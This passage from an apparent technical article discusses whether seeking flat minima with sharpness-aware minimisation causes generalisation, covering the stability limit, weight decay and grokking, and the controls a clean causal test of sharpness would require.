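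So flatness wasn't enough to produce generalisation, but seeking it helped once there was weight decay. Harwani explains this using the stability limit. In a direction with curvature c, SAM behaves approximately as if the curvature were c(1 + γc), where γ is larger when SAM takes its gradient from further uphill. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum with a curvature of 15. But if γ is 0.05, the effective curvature for SAM is 26.25, which is above the limit, so SAM can't stay there. In Harwani's simple model, weight decay shrinks the memorising solution's weights until the solution is too sharp for SAM to stay at.

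However, Power and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay after a very long run, so some of the SAM-only networks might have generalised with longer training. Harwani also notes that another optimiser reached generalising solutions with much larger weights, and limits the conclusion about weight norm to the optimisers in the experiments.

### What a clean causal test must hold fixed

Making a solution flatter without changing the function it computes can't change its test error. A causal test therefore has to measure whether a preference for flatness during training leads to functions that generalise better. The networks being compared need the same architecture, parameterisation, training data, augmentation, starting weights and order of examples.

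The networks also need to end at the same training loss, with similar confidence in their predictions. Otherwise a difference in sharpness may only mean that one network trained for longer. The learning rate, batch size and weight decay must also stay the same, because each can affect generalisation other than through sharpness. Keeping weight decay the same may not be enough, because the intervention can change the size of the weights.

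The intervention should give the same update to networks that compute the same function, unlike the penalty that Han and colleagues used. It also needs a control that disturbs training just as much without changing the solution's sharpness, because otherwise the effect of sharpness can't be separated from the effect of making training harder. If the intervention didn't improve generalisation, that result would also be hard to interpret. As Jiang and colleagues point out, ordinary training may already favour the same solutions, so an explicit preference for them would add nothing.

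Matveev and colleagues' comparison of learning rates comes close to this design. But the norm of the weights generally rose as sharpness fell, so we can't tell from their results how much of the change in test loss was due to sharpness. Repeating the experiment with the norm held fixed would help to separate the two effects.
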